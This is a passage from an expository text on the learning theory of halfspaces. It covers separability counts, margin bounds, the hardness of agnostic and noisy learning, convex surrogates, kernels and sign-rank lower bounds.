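For four points in the plane, a bias adds a constant coordinate, so d = 3 and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 linearly separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two that are not separable are XOR and its complement. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, they are the two labellings that give the inner point a different label from the other three.

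The formula assumes that the points are in general position. For eight points in three dimensions with a bias, it gives 128 separable labellings, as the table in *Linear Separability* shows. Only 104 Boolean functions of three inputs are separable, because the eight possible inputs are the corners of a cube and some sets of four corners lie in a single plane. Such coincidences can only reduce the count.

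### Random labels are separable too

Dividing C(N, d) by 2ᴺ gives the probability that a hyperplane through the origin can separate N points with random labels. This is also the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce fewer than d heads. If N is at most d, there are too few tosses to produce d heads, so every labelling is separable. If N = 2d, exactly one of heads and tails comes up at least d times in the 2d − 1 tosses, so by symmetry half of the labellings are separable.

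Cover used the coin to describe how many randomly labelled points can arrive, one by one, before they stop being separable. This number has the same distribution as the number of tosses needed to get d heads, which is 2d on average. A linear classifier can therefore fit about two random labels per adjustable weight, as earlier experiments had suggested. In high dimensions, the change from separable to inseparable is abrupt. With d = 1,000, only about one labelling in a million is inseparable at 1,800 points, and only about one in 100,000 is separable at 2,200. Rotondo, Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2020) studied the same question for groups of related points instead of single ones.

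When there are more dimensions than examples, a separable training set is no evidence that the features are related to the labels. Suppose a medical study takes 20,000 measurements from each of 100 patients. Barring coincidences in the data, some hyperplane separates the sick from the healthy, but one would also exist if the researchers had assigned the diagnoses by tossing a coin. The same caution applies to separability in a language model's activations, which can have thousands of dimensions. If the medical study instead had 1,000 patients and ten measurements from each, the probability of separating random labels would be below 10⁻²⁷⁷, so a separating hyperplane would be strong evidence of a real pattern.

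Cover also asked when the training data determine the label of a new point. The label is ambiguous if one separating hyperplane puts the point on the positive side and another puts it on the negative side. By the counting argument, the label is ambiguous for C(N, d − 1) of the C(N, d) separable labellings. When d is large, this fraction stays close to one until N reaches 2d and then falls as about d/(N − d). The new point is still ambiguous for about half of the separable labellings at N = 3d and about a tenth at N = 11d.

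### Margins in place of dimensions

Support vector machines often classify new data well even with far more features than examples. Neither the VC bound nor Cover's count explains this. Cover pointed out that the 1964 analysis ignored the fact that real categories tend to form clusters and that training methods tend to put the hyperplane in the middle of the gap between them. Both tendencies increase the margin, and a large margin limits the number of possible labellings in any dimension.

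The proof is short. Scale the data so that no vector is longer than 1, and leave out the bias. Suppose that for every labelling of N points there is a unit vector w with yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ γ for all of them. Adding up the N inequalities gives

Nγ ≤ w·Σyᵢxᵢ ≤ ‖Σyᵢxᵢ‖.

If we choose the labels by tossing fair coins, the squared length of Σyᵢxᵢ is on average Σ‖xᵢ‖², because the cross terms average to zero. This is at most N, so at least one labelling must give a length of at most √N. For that labelling Nγ ≤ √N, so N ≤ 1/γ². Halfspaces can therefore shatter at most 100 points with a margin of 0.1, however many dimensions the space has. Novikoff's bound on the number of updates the perceptron algorithm makes is also 1/γ².

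The same calculation shows how large a margin must be to count as evidence that the labels follow a pattern. For at least three quarters of all labellings, the length of Σyᵢxᵢ is at most 2√N, so the margin is at most 2/√N, which is 0.02 for 10,000 points. Random labels very rarely allow a margin well above this, even in a space with so many dimensions that every labelling is separable.

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) bounds the error of a hard-margin SVM by 2BR/√N plus a term that depends on δ, where B is a limit on the length of w and R is the length of the longest data vector. If the data are scaled so that R = 1, a margin of γ corresponds to B = 1/γ. With a margin of 0.1, the first term falls to 10 percent at 40,000 examples. The VC formula gives a smaller number for up to about 70 features, but about 562 million for a million features.

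Margin bounds apply to fewer classifiers than VC bounds. *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (2026) notes that margin bounds cover specific large-margin classifiers, while a halfspace that merely fits the training data may have an arbitrarily small margin. Margin bounds also depend on the units of each feature, as the margin itself does.

### The tight bound of 2025

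Researchers spent 26 years working out exactly how the error depends on the margin. Peter Bartlett and John Shawe-Taylor proved in 1999 that a halfspace with margin γ on every training example has error at most a constant times ln²N/(γ²N), plus a small term for δ. In 2020, Grønlund and colleagues replaced ln²N with ln N and proved a lower bound that almost matched the new upper bound.

Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, closed the remaining gap. Let L be the fraction of training examples on which the margin is γ or less, including any that the halfspace misclassifies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of every halfspace is at most

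L + c × [ √( L × ( ln(e/L)/(γ²N) + ln(e/δ)/N ) ) + ln(eγ²N)/(γ²N) + ln(e/δ)/N ],

where c is a constant and γ can be anything from 1/√N to 1. If every example has a margin greater than γ, L is zero and only the last two terms remain. Otherwise one can choose a larger γ, which shrinks the terms with γ² but counts more examples in L.

The new bound has smaller logarithmic factors than the 2020 bound. With a million examples and a margin of 0.01, the old factor ln N is 13.8, while ln(eγ²N) is 5.6. If a tenth of the examples have a smaller margin, the factor under the square root falls from 13.8 to 3.3. Larsen and Schalburg accept that this improvement could be called small, but their bound matches the lower bound up to a constant, so no formula of this kind can be better by more than a constant factor.

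A particular halfspace can still do better, since the lower bound shows only that some halfspace with the given margin does this badly. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2026), in *Sharp margin-based generalization bounds for realizable SVM*, proved that the error of the exact hard-margin SVM is at most a constant times

(r²/γ² + ln(1/δ))/N,

where r is the length of the longest training vector. This has no factor that grows like ln N. It is a statistical reason to choose the widest margin itself, and not just a wide one.

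The 2025 theorem covers halfspaces on vectors that were fixed before training, so it does not explain why neural networks generalize. A network's output layer is linear too, but training adjusts the earlier layers to the same examples, and a flexible enough network can move the two classes far apart even if their labels are random. A wide margin in the final representation may therefore be little evidence that the network will generalize. The theorem does apply if someone freezes the network and trains a new linear classifier on fresh examples. For whole networks, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important than…* (Bartlett, 1996) proved a separate bound that depends on the size of the weights, not their number.

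### Other classes need as few examples

Needing few examples is a weak reason to prefer halfspaces to other simple rules, because the VC formula holds for every concept class. Balls, which label a point by whether it is within some distance of a center, also have VC dimension d + 1, so with ten features the formula gives 6,180 examples for both.

Boxes with sides parallel to the axes have VC dimension 2d, but Blumer and colleagues describe a method that needs fewer examples than the general formula gives. It returns the smallest box that contains all the positive examples. This box lies inside the true one, so its errors can only fall in 2d strips along the true box's faces. If each strip has probability ε/(2d) and contains at least one example, the total error is at most ε. Every strip contains an example with probability at least 1 − δ after (2d/ε) ln(2d/δ) examples, or 1,521 in the ten-feature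 case. The method is also fast, since it only needs the smallest and largest value of each feature among the positive examples.

Parity is a stronger example, because Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute it only if one of its tests examines the entire input. A parity rule picks some subset of n binary inputs and checks whether an odd number of them are 1. There are 2ⁿ such rules, and their VC dimension is n, one less than that of halfspaces. For 100 inputs, 740 examples are enough for 10 percent error with 99 percent confidence, by the argument for finite classes. Solving a system of linear equations modulo 2, one per example, quickly finds a rule that fits all the examples, but this method relies on every label being correct.

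Intersections of two halfspaces also have a VC dimension that grows only modestly with d, so a moderate number of examples determines a good rule. But finding a pair of halfspaces consistent with those examples is NP-hard.

Halfspaces have a small advantage in the exact sample size. The general formula contains a factor of log(1/ε), which Steve Hanneke showed in 2016 can be avoided for every class of finite VC dimension. His method takes a majority vote among several rules, and the result may not belong to the class. Bousquet and Hanneke (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, found that for halfspaces an efficient algorithm can reach the optimum and still return a single halfspace, which is possible only for some classes.

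The margin bound is a better statistical argument. *Margin in Abstract Spaces* (2026) describes learning with a margin as one of the main settings in which generalization does not depend on the number of parameters, but a margin does not remove this dependence for every class. For example, axis-aligned boxes in d dimensions can shatter the 2d points that lie on the axes at distance 1 from the origin. Each point is included by placing the corresponding face of the box at distance 1.5, or excluded by placing it at 0.5, so every point stays at least 0.5 from the boundary. With that margin, halfspaces through the origin can shatter at most four points at distance 1, in any number of dimensions.

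## Noisy labels and overlapping classes

The guarantees so far mostly assume that some halfspace classifies every example correctly. Real data sets with many more examples than features rarely allow this. One reason is that classes overlap. Suppose a measurement follows a bell curve in each of two equally common classes, with the same spread and with centers two standard deviations apart. The best threshold, halfway between the centers, still misclassifies 16 percent of cases. Labelling mistakes and a curved true boundary can also prevent separation. Collecting more data can destroy separability but never restore it. When the features outnumber the examples, the separating hyperplane fits the labelling errors along with the pattern.

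### Agnostic learning

Agnostic learning makes no assumption about how the labels arise. Let OPT be the lowest error that any halfspace achieves on the distribution. The learner must return, with high probability, a classifier with error at most OPT + ε. For the two bell curves, OPT is about 0.16, so with ε = 0.01 the classifier's error must be at most about 0.17.

The required number of examples, of order d/ε², is manageable, but the computation is difficult. If we knew which examples the best halfspace gets wrong, a linear program could fit the rest. In the lecture slides *Week 5*, Wang (2026) describes the agnostic problem as a hidden search over these sets of mistakes. N examples have 2ᴺ subsets, but by Cover's formula, halfspaces can produce far fewer sets of mistakes. In one dimension there are only about 2N, and a computer can try them all. With ten features and 1,000 examples, there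 are about 5 × 10²³.

### Hardness of finding a good halfspace

A better search algorithm would not help much in the worst case. Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues (2006) proved in *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces* that, for any constant ε > 0, even if some halfspace classifies a fraction 1 − ε of the examples correctly, it is NP-hard to find one that classifies a fraction 1/2 + ε correctly. Getting half right is trivial, because any hyperplane does so under one of the two ways of labelling its sides. Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra independently proved the same result for points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1.

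The proof by Feldman and colleagues starts from linear equations. They show that even if some w satisfies almost all the equations in a system, it is NP-hard to find a w that satisfies more than a tiny fraction. An equation a·w = c can then become two inequalities,

a·w > c − δ and a·w < c + δ.

A w that solves the equation satisfies both inequalities, while a w that misses by more than δ satisfies exactly one. The figure of one half arises because a w that misses nearly every equation by more than δ still satisfies about half the inequalities.

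Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) proved in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* that the task remains NP-hard even when a rule as simple as a monomial (an AND of some inputs or their negations) fits a fraction 1 − ε of the examples.

### Allowing any kind of classifier

All of these results concern proper learning, in which the learner must return a halfspace. An improper learner may return any rule that a computer can evaluate quickly, as long as it predicts about as well as the best halfspace. *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (Racca, Sanyal and Singhal, 2026) gives the usual reason for wanting a proper learner, which is that a halfspace is compact and easy to interpret. Someone who only needs predictions can do without these properties.

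Improper learning, where the learner may return something other than a halfspace, is also hard. Bhattacharyya et al., in *Hardness of Learning Noisy Halfspaces Using Polynomial Thresholds*, extended the NP-hardness result to learners that return the sign of a polynomial of any constant degree. Daniely (2015), in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, proved hardness for learners that may return any kind of hypothesis, assuming that certain random logical formulas are hard to refute.

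In *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, Tiegel (2023) replaced that assumption with a more standard one, that finding short vectors in a lattice is hard in the worst case. A lattice is the set of all integer combinations of some basis vectors, and much of modern cryptography relies on the difficulty of this problem. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn halfspaces in M dimensions with error noticeably below 1/2. This holds even when OPT is as small as exp(−(log M)^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1, so OPT can tend to zero as M grows.

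The construction places positive examples in thin, evenly spaced slabs perpendicular to a secret vector, and negative examples in slabs halfway between them. No fast algorithm can distinguish either class from an ordinary Gaussian cloud without knowing the vector, so the labels look random. Anyone who knows the vector can classify almost every point correctly with a polynomial that changes sign between neighboring slabs. Using all monomials up to that polynomial's degree as coordinates turns this classifier into a halfspace in a larger space.

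Tiegel also notes that the problem is easy when OPT is at most about (log M)/M. The probability that a sample of about M examples contains no mistakes then shrinks only polynomially, so a learner can keep drawing samples until linear programming succeeds. Slightly more noise makes the general problem intractable.

### Gaussian inputs

The slabs are an unnatural distribution of inputs, so researchers have studied the case where the inputs follow a standard Gaussian and only the labels are arbitrary. The main method is polynomial regression, which Adam Kalai and colleagues introduced. It finds the polynomial p of a fixed degree that minimizes the average of |p(x) − y|, then labels x by whether p(x) exceeds a threshold t.

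The method tolerates noise because its loss is the absolute error |p(x) − y|. Let f be the best halfspace, with outputs ±1 and error rate OPT. It differs from y by 2 on its mistakes, so the average of |f(x) − y| is 2·OPT. If some polynomial is within ε of f on average, the best polynomial p has an average loss of at most 2·OPT + ε. Thresholding p(x) at a value chosen uniformly at random between −1 and 1 mislabels an example with probability at most |p(x) − y|/2. The average error is therefore at most OPT + ε/2, and some threshold does at least that well.

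The method is slow because the polynomial's degree must be of order 1/ε². For ε = 0.1 that means about 100, ignoring constants, and a polynomial of degree 100 in 100 variables has about 9 × 10⁵⁸ coefficients. Statistically, the problem requires of order d/ε² examples, which is 10,000 here. In general the method takes time d^O(1/ε²). Under the same lattice assumption, Tiegel showed that the exponent must grow almost as fast as 1/ε². Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression*, reached a similar conclusion from another cryptographic problem, Learning with Errors, where the task is to detect a hidden linear rule in noisy modular arithmetic.

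Requiring the output to be a halfspace adds little running time here. In *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals*, Tikhonov and Vasilyan (2026) gave a proper algorithm whose running time has the same dependence on d as the best improper algorithm's.

Polynomial regression also works for log-concave inputs, a family that includes the Gaussian and other distributions whose tails fall at least exponentially. Bun and Steinke (2014), in *Weighted Polynomial Approximations*, showed that it fails just beyond this family. If the density falls like exp(−|x|^0.99), polynomials of any degree stay at least a fixed distance from the sign function. Their counterexample is one-dimensional, where trying every threshold easily solves the problem, so the failure is due to polynomial regression rather than the difficulty of the task.

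### Convex surrogates and distant mistakes

In practice, few people attempt to minimize the number of mistakes directly. As w and b vary, that number stays constant and then jumps, so its gradient is useless. The usual remedy is a convex surrogate, a bowl-shaped function of y(w·x + b) that is never below the zero-one loss. The logistic loss is one, after division by log 2. Another is the hinge loss,

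max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)),

which is zero for examples that satisfy the hard-margin SVM's constraint and grows linearly for the rest. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global one, so gradient descent finds it, and linear programming can also minimize the hinge loss.

On separable data, minimizing the hinge loss gives a classifier with no training mistakes. When the data are not separable, as Wang points out, the standard guarantee compares the result with the lowest surrogate loss rather than the lowest error. The classifier that minimizes the surrogate loss can be quite different from the one that minimizes the error.

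Take 103 points on a line:

| Position | Points | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 50 | −1 |
| 1 | 10 | +1 |
| 5 | 40 | +1 |
| 9 | 3 | −1 (wrong) |

A threshold at 0 makes three mistakes, the fewest possible. The score x gives this threshold. Its hinge loss is zero on the 100 correctly labeled points and 10 on each of the three mislabeled points at 9, for a total of 30. The flatter score (x − 2)/3 reduces the combined loss on the mislabeled points to 10, but it puts the ten points at 1 on the wrong side, which adds 13.3. The total of 23.3 is the lowest for any linear score, so minimizing the hinge loss moves the boundary to 2 and makes 13 mistakes. If the three mislabeled points are at 100 instead of 9, the minimizer is the constant score −1, which misclassifies all 50 positive points.

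Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, give an example that defeats every convex surrogate at once. In one version, 45 percent of the points are at 0.1 with the label +1, 45 percent are at −0.1 with the label −1, and the remaining 10 percent have the wrong label, half of them at 1 and half at −1. By symmetry, we can leave out the bias. If φ is the surrogate, the average loss of the score wx is

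0.9 φ(0.1w) + 0.1 φ(−w),

and its slope at w = 0 is (0.09 − 0.1)φ′(0). Useful surrogates have φ′(0) < 0, so the slope is positive and the minimum lies at a negative w. The classifier has the right threshold with its sides reversed, and it is wrong 90 percent of the time.

The example works because the correct points are close to the boundary. For data scaled to length at most 1, let ν be the share of examples that the best halfspace either misclassifies or classifies with a margin below γ. Ben-David and colleagues proved that minimizing the hinge loss, with the length of w limited to 1/γ, gives an error of at most (1/γ + 1)ν. They also proved that for every convex surrogate, there is a distribution on which the error is at least half that bound or one half, whichever is smaller. With γ = 0.1 and ν = 1 percent, the hinge loss guarantees an error of at most 11 percent, and no convex surrogate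 can guarantee less than 5.5 percent. The logistic loss behaves similarly, but for the exponential loss the worst-case error grows exponentially with 1/γ until it reaches a constant.

A feature map does not remove the problem. In *The complexity of learning halfspaces using generalized linear methods*, Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2012) studied learners that may choose any feature map in advance and minimize any convex surrogate over linear functions of bounded length in the new space. This covers all SVMs with kernels, which are shortcuts for computing dot products in that space. They proved that an efficient learner of this type can still have an error of about ν/γ, up to logarithmic factors. Guaranteeing an error of ν times a substantially smaller power of 1/γ takes a number of examples exponential in some power of 1/γ.

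Their hard case puts 70 percent of the main data at γ with the label +1 and 30 percent at −γ with the label −1. A small share λ of the data is noise, spread over an interval around zero and labeled +1 or −1 with equal probability. Large scores incur a high loss on the noise, because half of them have the wrong sign. This keeps the learned function's values small, and a low-degree polynomial with small values cannot be steep. The function therefore takes nearly the same value at γ and −γ, and the majority label makes that value positive. It misclassifies the points at −γ, which gives an error of almost 30 percent, although the threshold at zero has an error of only λ/2. Most of the proof reduces an arbitrary feature map to this one-dimensional case.

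### What efficient algorithms can still achieve

The outlook improves with assumptions about the noise or the inputs. Under random classification noise, each label flips independently with the same probability η < 1/2. Under Massart noise, the probability of a flip can vary from one input to another in an unknown way but never exceeds η. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, note that uneven error rates occur in human annotation, so the second model is more realistic. The best known polynomial-time guarantees are:

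| Inputs | Labels | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any | Halfspace, no noise | ε |
| Any | Random noise at rate η | η + ε, equal to OPT + ε |
| Any | Massart noise up to η | η + ε, possibly far above OPT |
| Any | Arbitrary | Barely below 1/2 |
| Gaussian | Arbitrary | C·OPT + ε, for a constant C |

In 1988, Robert Sloan raised the question of learning halfspaces with Massart noise, but for three decades nobody knew how to reach even 49 percent error when 1 percent of the labels were noisy in this way. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos solved the problem in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2019) by using a convex loss repeatedly on different parts of the data.

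Their loss charges (1 − λ)|w·x| for a wrong answer and gives back λ|w·x| for a right one, with λ close to η. The expected loss at x is therefore

(err(x) − λ)|w·x|,

where err(x) is the chance that the classifier mislabels x. The true halfspace has err(x) ≤ η everywhere, so with λ slightly above η its total is negative, and so is the minimizer's. The minimizer may still be poor overall. But a negative total means that the error, weighted by distance from the hyperplane, averages less than λ, so there must be a cutoff beyond which the error rate is below λ. The algorithm classifies the points beyond the cutoff, removes them and starts again on the rest. The output is a list of halfspaces applied in order, which makes the method improper, although later work found a proper version.

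The guarantee of η can be weak. If 1 percent of inputs have a 30 percent chance of a wrong label and the rest have none, OPT is at most 0.3 percent but η is 30 percent. This gap is probably unavoidable. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues showed that if Learning with Errors is as hard as cryptographers believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can in general guarantee an error below a constant fraction of η, even when OPT is tiny.

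A margin makes the task easier. According to *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025), Massart noise is no harder to handle than random noise when there is a margin. In *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025), Massart noise barely increases the number of examples needed, as long as η is not close to 1/2. Gaussian inputs help even more. *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) gives an algorithm that reaches an error of OPT + ε. It runs in polynomial time if η is a fixed number below 1/2 and the halfspace is not too lopsided.

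For arbitrary labels, the practical compromise is an error proportional to OPT. Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*, achieved this for hyperplanes through the origin and log-concave inputs by running stochastic gradient descent on a smoothed zero-one loss. This loss is an S-shaped function of the distance from the hyperplane, so a mislabelled point adds at most 1 to the loss however far away it is. The loss is not convex, but with the right amount of smoothing, every hyperplane where gradient descent can settle has an error proportional to OPT. They also proved that convex surrogates do worse even on Gaussian inputs, by a factor of order √log(1/OPT), when the noise flips the labels far from the origin. At an OPT of 1 percent, that factor is only about 2, ignoring constants.

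Reaching OPT + ε is harder, even for hyperplanes through the origin. The best polynomial-time algorithms achieve it only for a fixed ε. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, April 2026) proves that in polynomial time ε cannot shrink as fast as 1/(log d)^(1/2+c) for any c > 0, again assuming that Learning with Errors is hard. Known algorithms reach an ε of order 1/√log d in slightly more than polynomial time, so little room for improvement remains. The 2023 proof gave the same limit but did not cover hyperplanes through the origin, because it used two parallel hyperplanes and at most one of them could pass through the origin.

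### Why surrogates usually work anyway

Logistic regression and SVMs work well on many noisy data sets. This is consistent with the hardness results, because the worst cases are distributions built around a cryptographic secret, and there is no reason to expect ordinary measurements to look like that. In the Gaussian lower bounds, the labels alternate in stripes along a secret direction, so even the best hyperplane is only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and a practitioner who failed to find it would lose little accuracy.

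Overlap by itself is also fairly harmless. For the two bell curves, with centers at 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1, the log odds of the positive class are 2x. Logistic regression assumes linear log odds, so with enough data it finds w = 2 and b = 0, which puts the threshold at 0, the best possible position. Most of the errors lie close to this threshold, where both the logistic and the hinge loss are small. The log odds are also linear in any dimension if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance.

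The realistic danger is a group of examples far on the wrong side of the boundary, such as a batch with swapped labels, a sensor fault or a subpopulation that follows a different rule. Neither a low average loss nor a successful optimization rules this out. Inspecting the examples with the most negative y(w·x + b), and comparing the training error with that of a bounded loss, can help reveal such a group. Ben-David and colleagues note that theorems guaranteeing the best possible error from a surrogate apply when the class contains the best rule of any kind, which for a linear classifier means that the best rule is linear. If it is not, a different loss can at most bring the error down to OPT. Lowering OPT requires better features, but no function of the existing measurements can separate two cases with identical measurements and different labels.

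## Feature maps that make data separable, and what they cost

The feature map φ(x) = (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂) makes XOR linearly separable by leaving three corners of the square in place and lifting (1, 1) out of the plane. With w = (1, 1, −2) and b = −0.5, the corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) get scores of −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which all have the right sign. In terms of the original inputs, the score is −2(x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½), so the boundary in the square is the pair of lines x₁ = ½ and x₂ = ½.

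### The kernel trick

Adding products becomes impractical when there are many inputs. With 1,000 inputs, φ would need about 8.5 trillion coordinates to hold every product of up to five of them. The kernel trick gives the same classifier without ever computing φ(x). For the perceptron algorithm, it works as follows:

1. The algorithm starts with w = 0 and adds yφ(x) after each mistake. At any time, w is therefore Σαᵢyᵢφ(xᵢ), where αᵢ is the number of mistakes so far on example i.
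2. The score of an input x is w·φ(x) = Σαᵢyᵢ φ(xᵢ)·φ(x), so φ appears only inside dot products.
3. For some maps, a short formula K(x, x′), the kernel, gives the dot product φ(x)·φ(x′) directly. With two inputs, (1 + x·x′)² is the dot product for the map φ(x) = (1, √2x₁, √2x₂, x₁², x₂², √2x₁x₂).
4. The algorithm stores the counts αᵢ instead of w and evaluates K wherever it needs a dot product.

The ordinary perceptron cycles forever on XOR. With the kernel (1 + x·x′)², and with the corners visited in the order (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1), it stops after 21 updates. The corners account for 7, 5, 5 and 4 of these updates, in that order, and their final scores are −1, 2, 2 and −3.

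Mark Aizerman, Emmanuel Braverman and Lev Rozonoer introduced the kernel perceptron in 1964. The kernel trick also works for the hard-margin SVM, because its weight vector w is also a weighted sum of examples. With the trick, the amount of computation depends on the number of examples instead of the number of features. A million examples have about half a trillion pairs, each with its own kernel value, and every prediction needs one kernel value for each example with a positive weight.

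### Why separability alone is an empty achievement

The Gaussian kernel, K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)), corresponds to a map into infinitely many dimensions. The kernel equals 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and the width σ controls how fast. Under this map, every finite set of distinct points is linearly separable, however the points are labeled.

Suppose there are N points, σ is small enough that K is below 1/N for every pair of different points, and αᵢ = 1 for every example. The score at xⱼ is then yⱼ plus N − 1 other terms, each smaller than 1/N in size. Those terms add up to less than 1 in size, so the score has the same sign as yⱼ. For 1,000 points, σ can be one quarter of the smallest distance between any two of them.

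The construction works equally well on random labels, so its success is not evidence of any pattern in the data. As σ shrinks, the mapped points approach perpendicular unit vectors, in effect giving each example its own dimension. The vector w then has length √N and the scores have size 1, so the margin is 1/√N. Ben-David, Eiron and Simon (2002), in *Limitations of Learning Via Embeddings in Euclidean Half Spaces*, call this the trivial embedding and note that it cannot yield any useful generalization. The margin bounds give no useful guarantee here either, since they are informative only when the margin is well above 1/√N.

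A wider Gaussian kernel still separates every labelling, but the margin then depends on the labels. It can be large if nearby points mostly share a label and is tiny otherwise. Kernel methods can therefore generalize well when the labels vary smoothly on the scale of the kernel width σ. Finding a separator in the mapped space is evidence of good generalization only if the dimension is small or the margin is large.

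### One map for a whole concept class

Feature maps suggest a universal method for learning, which is to map the data to a space where a hyperplane separates the classes and then run a fast algorithm for halfspaces. For a single known rule f, this always works in one dimension, because the map φ(x) = f(x) sends every positive input to 1 and every negative input to −1. However, computing this map requires already knowing f.

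A fixed feature map must turn every rule in the concept class into a halfspace, because the learner chooses the map before knowing which rule is correct. Neural networks avoid this by fitting the map to the labels. For a class over n possible inputs, n dimensions are always enough, one for each input. The sign rank of the class, or its dimension complexity, is the smallest number of dimensions that is enough when all the hyperplanes pass through the origin.

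The name comes from matrices. A class of rules can be written as a matrix with a row for each rule, a column for each input and the labels ±1 as entries. If a map φ into r dimensions makes the inputs linearly separable under every rule, each rule c has a weight vector w_c such that w_c·φ(x) has the same sign as the entry for c and x. These dot products form a matrix of rank at most r. Conversely, any matrix of rank r with the right signs factors into weight vectors and mapped inputs with r coordinates each. The question of how many dimensions are needed also arises in document search, where the rows are queries and the columns are documents.

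A large table of labels can have a small sign rank. For example, N rules that each label a different one of N points positive form an N-by-N table. If φ places the points on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the rest, and a constant coordinate for the bias makes three dimensions in total. *Sign rank versus VC dimension* (Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2016) shows that the sign rank of this table is exactly three when N is at least 4, and that every class of VC dimension 1 has sign rank at most three. The sign rank is never smaller than the VC dimension, because halfspaces through the origin in r dimensions shatter at most r points.

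### Parities and Forster's theorem

There are 2ⁿ parity rules on n bits, one for each subset of the bits. A single feature map that makes all of them linearly separable needs at least 2^(n/2) dimensions, a lower bound on what is called their sign rank.

This follows from a theorem that Jürgen Forster published in 2002. By this theorem, the sign rank of an N-by-N table M is at least N/‖M‖, where ‖M‖ is the spectral norm of M, the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector. Hardt and Vijayaraghavan's lecture notes, *Razborov Disjointness Lower Bound, Forster's Theorem*, give a short proof that compares two estimates of one sum.

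Suppose a map into r dimensions works. Forster's main lemma shows that a linear change of coordinates, followed by rescaling every vector to length 1, can spread the mapped inputs evenly over all directions without changing any sign. (If necessary, a tiny shift first puts them in general position.) "Evenly" means that for every unit vector w, the sum of (w·φ(x))² over all N inputs is exactly N/r. No dot product of unit vectors exceeds 1 in size, so |w·φ(x)| is at least (w·φ(x))². Adding up over all rules and inputs gives

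Σ|w_c·φ(x)| ≥ N²/r.

Because each w_c·φ(x) has the same sign as M(c, x), the left side equals the sum of M(c, x) w_c·φ(x). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds that sum by N‖M‖ for any unit vectors. Hence N²/r ≤ N‖M‖, so r ≥ N/‖M‖.

Two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all inputs, so any two rows of the parity table M are perpendicular. Each row also has length √N, so M stretches every vector by exactly √N. With N = 2ⁿ, the sign rank of M is at least 2^(n/2).

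For 100 bits, that is more than a quadrillion dimensions. When the labels are correct, the problem can be solved quickly with linear equations modulo 2, so recasting it as learning a halfspace makes an easy problem impractical.

Kernels do not help, because the margin is also tiny. If every |w_c·φ(x)| were at least γ, the sum would be at least N²γ, but it would still be at most N‖M‖. So γ is at most 2^(−n/2) in any number of dimensions, which is no better than the trivial embedding's margin.

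### Most classes of small VC dimension

Ben-David and colleagues showed that high sign rank is typical of classes with small VC dimension, not peculiar to parities. They considered classes of n rules over n inputs and let n grow while the VC dimension stayed below a fixed number 2d. For all but a vanishing share of these classes, the sign rank grows faster than n^(1 − 1/d − 1/2ᵈ). If the VC dimension is below 20, the exponent is about 0.9, while the trivial embedding uses n dimensions, an exponent of 1.

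The proof works by counting tables. In r dimensions, the mapped inputs and weight vectors consist of 2nr numbers, and by an earlier theorem they can produce only about 2 to the power nr log n different tables. The number of tables with VC dimension below 2d is 2 to a much higher power unless r is nearly as large as n, so most of these tables require nearly n dimensions.

When d is large, most of these classes also have no embedding, in any number of dimensions, with a margin much above the trivial 1/√n. Both results still hold if each halfspace is allowed to misclassify a small share of the inputs, as long as that share shrinks as n grows.

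Using these maps means losing a good guarantee on sample size. For a class of VC dimension 19, the general formula gives about 10,700 examples for 10 percent error with 99 percent confidence, regardless of the number of inputs. After the map, the learner chooses among halfspaces in a space whose dimension grows almost as fast as the number of inputs, and neither the VC bound nor the margin bound is useful.

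It is less clear how much this matters in practice, since a typical class in this count has no structure that anyone would look for. Ben-David and colleagues raise this objection themselves, asking "who cares about the vast majority?" if the important classes embed well. They point out that monomials and some other classes that learning theorists often study need exponentially fewer dimensions than the majority. They conclude that a universal learning machine of this kind is too ambitious a goal without further restrictions.

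Alon and colleagues gave a partial answer by proving that any N rules over N inputs with VC dimension d, for a fixed d of at least 2, have a sign rank of at most a constant times N^(1 − 1/d). They order the rules so that each input's label changes at most about N^(1 − 1/d) times from first to last. For each input, there is then a polynomial in the rule's position that has the right sign for every rule and a degree equal to the number of changes. Its coefficients serve as φ(x), and the powers of the position serve as the weights.

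For a million inputs and VC dimension 2, this formula gives about 1,000 dimensions, ignoring the constant, and some classes need nearly that many. So every class of finite VC dimension has a map that compresses the inputs at least somewhat. Alon and colleagues offer this as theoretical support for the practical success of linear classifiers, but the support weakens quickly as the VC dimension grows. At VC dimension 10, the formula gives about 250,000 dimensions for the same million inputs.

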